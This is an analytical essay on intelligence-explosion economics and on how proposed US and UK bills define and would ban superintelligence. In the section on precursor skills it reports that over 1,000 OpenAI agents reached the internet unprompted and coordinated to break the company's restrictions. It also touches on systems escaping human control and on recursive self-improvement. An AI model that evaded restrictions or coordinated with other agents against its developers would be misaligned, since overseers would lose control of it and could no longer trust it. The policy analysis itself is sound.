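| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | +41% | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | +12% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | none | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | −26% | 53 years |

Yudkowsky's series of halving times is the extreme case in which r is infinite, but an explosion doesn't require an infinite r. *From Grind to Grasp*, a paper from October 2026, points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements require more work, as long as the capacity to do that work grows faster. It cites the same economic research on declining productivity that Thorstad uses against the singularity.

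That research found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad is right that this refutes Bostrom, who assumed roughly constant effort. But transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years while research effort doubled only about four times. This implies an r of about 5, far above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. Chip progress didn't accelerate without limit because chips weren't doing the research. Declining research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, and a sceptic has to show that it declines fast enough to prevent one.

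Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, published an analysis by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. Their range includes values below 1, so they can't rule out that there would be no explosion.

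Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But in the model, research can speed up without the machines becoming more intelligent, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same AI researcher.

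But copies may duplicate work or have to wait for each other's results. Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who planned their moves together online, led by four chess masters. He blames their defeat on the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid. Some waiting would remain, because certain steps have to follow others no matter how many workers there are. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI systems have taken over research. An estimate of r from past data already includes the losses from duplication and waiting among human researchers, but nobody knows how large those losses would be among a million copies of one program.

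### Experiments need chips

The model above treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If those tests can't keep up, extra thinking will be wasted. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips with more thought. If σ is above 1, thought can replace chips well enough for research to keep growing, but if it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits how far research can grow.

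Suppose that chips and labour matter equally at the start, that the number of chips never changes, and that AI systems increase the labour a thousandfold. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises about 266 times. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would make it more than double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which made a software explosion look possible.

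Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. A company may need to test ideas on models close in size to its best one, and such tests became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all. An explosion would then require research to get easier so quickly that even a fixed team of human researchers would produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

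The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The definitions differ, and a wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be badly off. The more optimistic estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way.

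Good researchers can save chips by choosing experiments carefully and testing ideas on small models, but the small tests help only if their results carry over to large models. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms had improved training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. If the best algorithms show their value only in very large models, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could discover them but be unable to use them. The pattern may also have arisen because companies were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small ones.

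Thorstad's version of the bottleneck argument applies to any process with several parts. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the other tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration but not a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one and would be enough to alarm many people who support a ban.

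Some of the remaining slow tenth may be work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gives more research per chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. Because the tasks depend on each other, extra copies of an AI system are of limited use until the system can also do the tasks left to people. The paper leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training, so it can't show that automating all of those tasks would lead to an explosion.

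### AI systems at work on AI

The most careful attempt to combine these pieces with current data concludes that an explosion hasn't begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff or chips. The loop has to be strong enough at every stage, so they multiply three numbers:

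returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate that the first number, r, is 1, because AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing have also roughly tripled. For the last number they use Epoch AI's capabilities index. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as tripling computing, adding about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so that the next year's tripling in efficiency could happen without more staff or chips. That works out at about 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

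They compared this with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI, and a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent required. At that rate, a year of better algorithms would almost double research effort instead of tripling it.

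Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only part of what research needs, so a gain for engineers produces a smaller gain for research. Both corrections would lower the 9 per cent figure.

On the other hand, the 9 per cent may understate recent returns, because it is an average over more than a year and the gains probably came late. If the first ten points made staff only 1.5 times as productive and the last six did the rest, each of those six would have been worth about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. That split is invented, but no published data rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues say that returns have been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible. Their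 calculation also leaves out newer models.

Other measurements point to a rapid increase in how much AI contributes to AI research, without showing how much faster the research goes. They come mostly from the companies that build the systems, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
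| Choices between research options | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the models of 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on AI coding inside the company | 100 times as large after six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |

None of these is a measure of progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many useful discoveries, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase is in what it spends, from a starting point it hasn't published. If effort has grown that quickly while algorithms have kept improving at the old rate, returns to research are lower than the estimate of 1. The comparison of research choices comes closer to the ability that Walsh said machines lacked, because it tests judgement about how to improve AI. But the same generation of models did poorly on complicated debugging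 problems, even though it beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation tasks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a greater role for AI in research from a sustained loop, in which the improvements from each cycle add to the capacity for the next. To show such a loop, researchers would need to see progress speed up while staff and chips stayed the same. No company has run that experiment, and the effect is hard to see in ordinary data because both inputs are tripling every year.

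Forecasters were cautious before most of this evidence arrived. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different things, because a system could build its successor without help but no faster than people would have.

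### Superintelligence without an explosion

An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as writing software, proving theorems and tuning algorithms, and these are the skills that speed up AI research. The same systems might improve slowly at negotiation or at running a hospital, where good data is scarce and nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right. AI research could then accelerate sharply without producing a system that beats everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility that a narrow system discovers a better way of learning that quickly broadens its abilities.

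Superintelligence does not require an intelligence explosion either. If their estimate is right, AI has made all its progress so far without a self-sustaining loop. Companies hired more people and bought more chips, and the computing used for training grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010. More capable systems also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Walsh thinks superhuman machines may well arrive without runaway growth, and that "we might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves".

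In the simple model, with a fixed number of chips and an r of 0.7, efficiency rises without limit but ever more slowly. The first thousandfold gain takes 53 years, and the next takes more than a thousand years. If superintelligence needed a millionfold gain in software and the supply of chips had stopped growing, it would be impossible in practice on any timescale that matters to a government. The supply could stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the economy may not expand fast enough to pay for ever larger investments, and that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A sceptic who makes this argument has to defend a forecast about money, energy and chips rather than rely on the absence of an explosion.

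Thorstad says that his reasons for doubt don't make the singularity physically impossible. He is disputing a particular argument for catastrophe, in which a machine becomes vastly superior within days or months and takes control before anyone can react. Without that speed, he argues, people who fear AI must also explain how one system could gain control while rivals and governments have time to respond, how a machine with less extreme abilities could cause a catastrophe, and why today's generation should act when later ones will be richer and better informed.

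Thorstad's last point bears most directly on legislation. Safety rules written for the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-coded instructions, would have been of little use for neural networks. A law drafted now could similarly describe the wrong technology if superintelligence is fifty years away. A legislator who accepts his doubts therefore has a reason to wait, but not a reason to think superintelligence is impossible.

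How safe it is to wait depends on r. Suppose a government decides to act only after AI software has doubled in efficiency three times, each time faster than before. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.2, growth in the simple model becomes infinite about six and a half years after the third doubling. If r is 2, that happens after about 14 months. Real growth would hit physical limits before it became infinite, and bottlenecks might stop it much earlier. But present estimates of r are too imprecise to distinguish these cases, and the government would need the remaining time to pass a law and probably to agree on it with other countries.

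## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to be prohibited by law?

Legislators can define superintelligence clearly enough to prohibit it, but each kind of definition has a drawback. A definition that compares AI systems with people is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, but developers and courts would struggle to apply it. A definition based on what a system could do to a government avoids that comparison but is hard to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. A definition could also use the amount of computing used to train a system, which is easy to measure but poorly predicts what the system can do.

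### The wording of three bills

The oldest of the three bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), wouldn't ban superintelligence. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

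According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work unsupervised for extended periods in settings without fixed limits, "match or exceed" people at mental work in most domains, and perhaps change itself to escape human control. This definition would have little legal effect, because the bill's duties fall on developers of "advanced" systems. CongressDocket, another unofficial summary, describes those as systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On superintelligence, the department would only assess whether the systems it tested might reach it and propose responses, which could include nationalisation. Vague wording does little harm when a term only guides research, but Sanders and Casar needed a definition for a law that could send people to prison.

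Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", either as built or after easy modification. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, set a higher bar, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

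By 23 September, when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, an AI that only matched people no longer counted as superintelligence. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the press release, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill itself says most domains "or tasks".

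In the UK, Sobel's bill reportedly follows a draft by ControlAI. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines its target by the ability to defeat four "relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't compare AI systems with people.

| Text | Performance test | Power test |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Matches or exceeds people across most domains, operates alone for long periods and could modify itself to escape control | None on its own |
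| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Could disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Sanders and Casar, as introduced on 23 September 2026 | Exceeds people across most domains or tasks | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
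| ControlAI's draft | None | Can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or evade the authorities |

Under both versions of the Sanders and Casar definition, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. In describing the introduced bill, the sponsors no longer mention "undermining" the government. That change was sensible because people often accuse newspapers and social media of undermining governments.

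None of these bills is close to becoming law. The US bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's help, and the government has already rejected it. The bills' wording still matters, because legislators copy one another. The phrase "match or exceed" in the Sanders and Casar summary, for example, appears to come from Hawley's bill.

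### Whose performance, and in how many domains?

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at the media organisation Young Voices, argues in Townhall that a ban would rest on "flimsy metrics". He says there is no technical, scientific or legal definition by which to determine when a company has achieved superintelligence. He is right that no such definition is in force, and the performance tests in the American bills leave a lot undecided.

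The sponsors' wording doesn't settle whose performance counts as "human". A chatbot might draft a lease better than a typical adult but worse than a good property lawyer. If the law means the typical adult, today's AI systems may already exceed human performance in many domains, but the threshold is much higher if it means the best specialist. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform "all humans".

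The word "most" is also a problem, because whether a system exceeds people in most domains depends on how officials divide the domains. Suppose they list seven: mathematics, programming, law, medicine, teaching, negotiation and design. A system that beats people only at mathematics, programming and law wins in three of the seven, so it is legal. If the officials then split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the system wins in five of nine and becomes illegal, although nothing about it has changed.

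Counting the domains in which a system outperforms people doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, because each domain is compared separately. But the count gives every domain equal weight, so splitting mathematics into three domains triples its weight. Kelly's objection therefore has some force against "most domains". It has much less against "essentially all", because the system must then outperform people nearly everywhere, however the list is divided.

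Regulators could solve much of this by publishing a list of the domains, the tests and the group of people to compare against. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, and Congress could let the department write that list. Drug law provides a precedent. Congress lets the attorney general add substances to the list of controlled drugs, and in 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the power to add them temporarily. A published list would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know what was prohibited.

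A legislator might instead try to cap how intelligent a system may become relative to people. A cap on each separate skill would forbid pocket calculators and chess programs. A cap on overall intelligence would need the scale that Kelly says doesn't exist. Epoch AI's capabilities index couldn't serve as that scale, because it gives no score for people.

A ban also can't rely on the word "superintelligence" to define what it prohibits. In September 2026, President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. When officials use the term for all AI, a ban that doesn't define it could be interpreted in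 almost any way.

### A definition by power over the state

ControlAI uses an **outcome-based definition**, which identifies a system by what it could do to people or institutions. Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities.

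This definition doesn't cover the same systems as the usual meaning of the word. A system that far surpassed every human at mathematics and science but had no means of defeating the police would fall outside it, at least until someone found a way to use that ability against the state. The definition also doesn't require broad ability, so a narrow program that could shut down the army's communications might qualify even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

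The program also doesn't have to act on its own. The draft counts certain lesser abilities only if a system can use them "independently", without meaningful human direction, but clause 3 has no such condition. Read literally, it could cover a weapon that people control. The draft would also bind the Crown, which includes the Ministry of Defence. An adaptive AI weapon that could disable an enemy's command network could probably disable Britain's too, so the ministry might commit a crime by building it. If ControlAI wants to ban only systems that could escape human control, it could fix this by adding the word "independently" to clause 3.

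"Circumvent" is the weakest of the five verbs. A program that helps a burglar avoid patrols circumvents the police, but the definition also requires serious damage to national security, which such a program doesn't cause. That requirement keeps the definition from being absurdly broad, though it leaves a court a lot to decide.

Raus thinks lawmakers should regulate what AI does, "not how intelligent it becomes". Although this could support an outcome-based law, his examples are fraud, hacking and the theft of intellectual property, which existing laws punish after they happen. Punishment after the fact works less well for the overthrow of a government, because there might be no one left to prosecute it.

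Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the US bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws already ban some dangerous things before they cause harm. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. But a laboratory can usually identify anthrax from a sample, while an AI model's abilities become apparent only when someone tests it, and a poor test may miss them.

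Nobody could safely test whether a system can overthrow a government by letting it try. Investigators would need indirect evidence, such as the system's attack on a copy of a police network or an exercise in which soldiers try to shut it down. Such evidence could help a court apply the British test, which concerns particular institutions with known defences. It would be much weaker for the power test in the American bill, because a court would have to extrapolate from a simulated break-in to the disempowerment of humanity.

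### Systems already in use

The Sanders and Casar summary came out on the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. If he was right, Astra could reasonably be said to "match" people across a broad range of tasks, and it would have been banned under the summary's definition. Brockman has an interest in praising his company's products, so his remark isn't strong evidence about Astra, but it shows that the definition set a low threshold.

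Dropping "match" in the introduced bill raised the threshold, but whether current systems meet it still depends on the list of domains and the people they are compared with.

The clause about easy modification in the September summary causes a separate problem, because a system that was legal when released could become illegal when a stranger found an easy way to improve it. Users can give a model new tools, and anyone can train it further if the company has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

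Schlangen objects mainly to another definition in the bill. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and the one he discusses most is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. He points out that Sanders and Casar said, when introducing the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He concludes that, by their own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are developing now.

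His reading of the bill seems right, but he is objecting to the policy more than to the definition. Casar said in the September press release that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He evidently wants the law to cover some current systems. The sponsors also put the new department in charge of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect developers to modify existing models and stop building new ones.

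Casar described AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", which would be a large change, but the bill covers AI that "greatly accelerates" human research, which could include a good programming assistant. Schlangen cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. He says people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. But according to Schlangen, the present bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it, so a narrower bill would need to. The definition would have to distinguish a self-sustaining loop from AI that merely helps engineers, and researchers can't yet reliably measure the difference.

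ControlAI's draft also covers abilities that current systems have. It names four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology. A system has the financial skill if it can independently obtain enough money or credit to buy services or "other resources", so an AI agent that could earn enough to rent a server would probably qualify. The draft restricts improving these skills, so a company could keep running its existing agent but would risk prosecution for training a better one.

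The break-ins of summer 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters. According to the September press release from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. That doesn't show that the agents could outperform people across most domains or defeat the police or the army, and they probably weren't superintelligent under either bill. But hacking without human direction is one of ControlAI's precursor skills, and the traits in the American bill include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

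### What a developer can know before training

A company planning to train a model knows how large the model will be and roughly how much data and computing power the training will use. But the company can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do, and it may not find out quickly. According to the press release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

This is the main reason legislators add thresholds based on **compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The company can calculate the number in advance, and inspectors can check it against electricity bills and records of chip use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and they run at a third of that speed on average. They would take about 35 days to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations. At an assumed rental price of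 $2 an hour for each chip, the job would cost about $17 million, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

Stan reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new department is fully staffed and has written clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such a system would need a charter from the department. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but it only presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, and a company can contest that. S. 2938 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

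The clearest definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, a threshold of 10^25 operations, identifies the systems that regulators should look at. The claim that superintelligence is incoherent doesn't affect this definition, since nobody thinks that a model becomes superintelligent by reaching the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, probably took about twice that many operations, and by Epoch AI's count more than 30 models had reached 10^25 by June 2025.

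Compute thresholds also go out of date. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, in about two years developers will need only 10^24 operations to do what takes 10^25 today. A fixed limit would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written for. Companies can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the large model took 10^26 operations and the small one took 10^24, the law has to specify whether to count both. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a different definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it.

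ControlAI's draft has no numerical threshold. It would require the home secretary to list compute as a "precursor resource" and would make designated suppliers keep records of who uses it and for what purpose, so far as they know. The records could be used to find people who might be building a superintelligence, but the amount of compute used wouldn't by itself make a system illegal.

Much of the draft instead defines the crime by what developers intend and how carefully they work, which they can know in advance. For example, it targets the "objective" of having AI systems carry out AI research with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

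This gives developers a usable rule, because they can stay within it by having a person approve each stage. It also leaves a loophole, since the person could approve everything without reading it. The draft's definition of the precursor skills rules out human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of material autonomy doesn't. The subsection on material autonomy also refers to itself where it should refer to the previous subsection. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they matter because the bill carries prison sentences.

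For precursor skills, ministers would prescribe precautions, such as filtering material about hacking out of the training data and making sure training doesn't reward hacking. Ministers would also have to explain to Parliament which threats the precautions address and why they don't restrict more than necessary. If a developer ignored the precautions, a court could treat that as evidence of recklessness.

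How restrictive this would be depends on whether a model's abilities are mostly separate or rest on one general ability, which researchers haven't settled. The draft requires precautions for abilities that aren't precursor skills but might improve those skills through shared knowledge or techniques. If one general ability underlies most of what a model does, training it to write better software or reason better about chemistry may also improve its ability to hack or design weapons. The rules could then cover nearly every improvement to a general-purpose model. If the abilities are mostly separate, developers could keep improving their models at medicine and translation without improving the dangerous skills.

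### Fair warning in criminal law

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it however they like. In 1926, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Employers couldn't tell which workers' wages counted, or how far the locality extended. A performance test for superintelligence has a similar defect if it doesn't specify which people and which domains count. The Sanders and Casar bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, so judges would probably examine it closely.

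The phrase "could lead to" might be even more vulnerable. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was, and they reached inconsistent answers. A judge deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence would likewise have to imagine how a technology might develop, and taken literally, the phrase might cover abilities as basic as reading.

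But a law can be imprecise without being void. In 1913 the Supreme Court held that the criminal part of the main antitrust law wasn't too vague to enforce, even though businesses had to judge for themselves which restraints on trade were unreasonable. Drug law bans chemicals "substantially similar" to controlled drugs, and courts have generally accepted that wording. The phrase "greatly accelerate" isn't obviously vaguer. Judges can also narrow a law to its clear cases, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 when it limited a fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. In the same way, a court might enforce the six listed traits and ignore the open-ended phrase. It might also discard the performance test and keep the power test, since either one is enough for a system to count as superintelligence.

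Courts tend to be more tolerant of vague wording when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. Schlangen notes that the bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. This concern is fair but limited, because recklessness in American criminal law usually means ignoring a risk the person was aware of. An engineer who had no idea that a model might qualify as superintelligence wouldn't normally be reckless, but a company might be if it carried on after seeing signs of this in its own test results.

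British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves the law in force until Parliament changes it. The wording of a ban would therefore matter more in the UK than in countries where judges can remove a bad clause. ControlAI's draft offers individuals a defence, but they would have to show that they didn't intend to take part in an offence, couldn't reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

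### Who decides that a system qualifies

A jury would usually have the final say in a criminal trial, but officials would have made most of the important decisions long before then. In the United States, the new department would decide which companies get charters and under what rules. In the UK, the home secretary would add to the list of precursors. A minister could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule.

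ControlAI's draft would also keep the government's tests secret. Inspectors could run a developer's system without letting the company watch or record the test, and the company couldn't keep the detailed results. This would stop developers from training their models to pass, which is a problem with published benchmarks. But a company might learn that its model had failed without finding out exactly why. And even if ministers published a threshold for how much a skill had improved, it would count only as evidence, so a developer who stayed below it could still lose in court.

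When the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, made the broader objection that such a statement couldn't be turned into workable policy. ControlAI's draft, which runs to dozens of clauses, shows that the policy can be written down. It's less clear whether it would work, because its central definition includes some things most people wouldn't call superintelligence and leaves out others that they would.

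Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, has suggested in debate with Ball and elsewhere that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they sell their most powerful systems, as drug companies do. This would keep a superintelligence off the market if nobody could show that it was safe, and the law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would work in a similar way for systems above 10^25 operations.

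Licensing makes the definition less important, because the law only has to identify who must apply, and a count of computing operations can do that. A licence to sell wouldn't be enough, though, if the danger begins while a company is still training or testing the system. Regulators would also have to decide what evidence of safety to accept, with few past cases to guide them if the system was unlike any they had seen.

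## If superintelligence is impossible, does banning it cost anything?

If nobody could ever build a superintelligence, a ban that covered only a finished one would have almost no downside. The 2026 British and American bills would have much larger downsides because they also restrict work that AI companies do now. A developer could go to prison for that work even if superintelligence were impossible.

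### The no-cost argument

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible seems to have no reason to oppose a ban on it, since forbidding people to do something they can't do takes nothing from them.

Campaigners have little reason to argue that nothing would be lost by banning something impossible, because they think superintelligence is possible. They usually claim that a ban can be narrow enough for most people not to notice. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said when he and Sanders presented their bill, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a ban on advanced AI research "doesn't need to affect the average person", since few people keep dozens of top-end AI chips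 at home. They say existing chatbots could stay, but admit that people would miss out on new developments, and they want exemptions for medical AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares weigh a small loss against human extinction. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban prevents no extinction, so nothing offsets the loss. The no-cost argument therefore works only if the loss is zero.

If superintelligence is impossible, a law that only made it a crime to operate one would do almost no harm, because nobody could break it and no company would have to change its plans. But supporters of a ban don't want such a law, because they think it would take effect too late. In *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for also outlawing research into more efficient AI algorithms, including the publication of new ones. Otherwise, they fear, people might one day train dangerous systems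 on ordinary computers that nobody could monitor. They call this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true". If superintelligence is impossible, their law would stop computer scientists from sharing ways to make ordinary AI more efficient, without preventing any superintelligence.

So the ban that costs a sceptic nothing is one that its supporters consider nearly useless, and the ban they want has a price.

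### The UK bill, clause by clause

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the draft behind Alex Sobel's bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The introduced bill defines superintelligence almost word for word as the draft does, judging by the definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, though other clauses may have changed.

Suppose nobody could ever build a system that meets this definition. This assumes more than the usual impossibility claim, because the definition requires only power over the authorities, not superiority at everything.

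| Clause of the draft | What it forbids | Could anyone still break it? | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Intentional work designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development | Yes | Life in prison |
| 7(1)(b) | Reckless disregard of the risk of developing one | Possibly | Life in prison |
| 9 | Deploying or operating one | No | Life in prison |
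| 13 | Ignoring official precautions against improving precursor skills | Yes | A fine, at a level ministers would set |
| 14 | Work towards automated AI research | Yes | Life in prison |
| 30 | Obstructing inspectors or disobeying an order to stop work | Yes | Two years in prison |

If superintelligence is impossible, only clause 9 has nothing to apply to. Clause 7 covers activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, so doing the work is a crime whether or not it could succeed. The clause also covers work that facilitates development, which under the draft includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

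Suppose an engineer works at a security company that breaks into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points. If she trains an AI agent to do this without supervision, she has probably improved its ability to attack computer systems, which is one of the four precursor skills, and she could in principle go to prison for life. Her belief that superintelligence is impossible wouldn't help her, because the clause applies whatever she thinks the skill will lead to. She also couldn't plead that the work was meant to be useful or was part of research into something else, since ControlAI expressly excludes both defences. A judge would be very unlikely to give her the maximum sentence, because under the draft courts must consider how senior an offender was and what she did to limit the risk.

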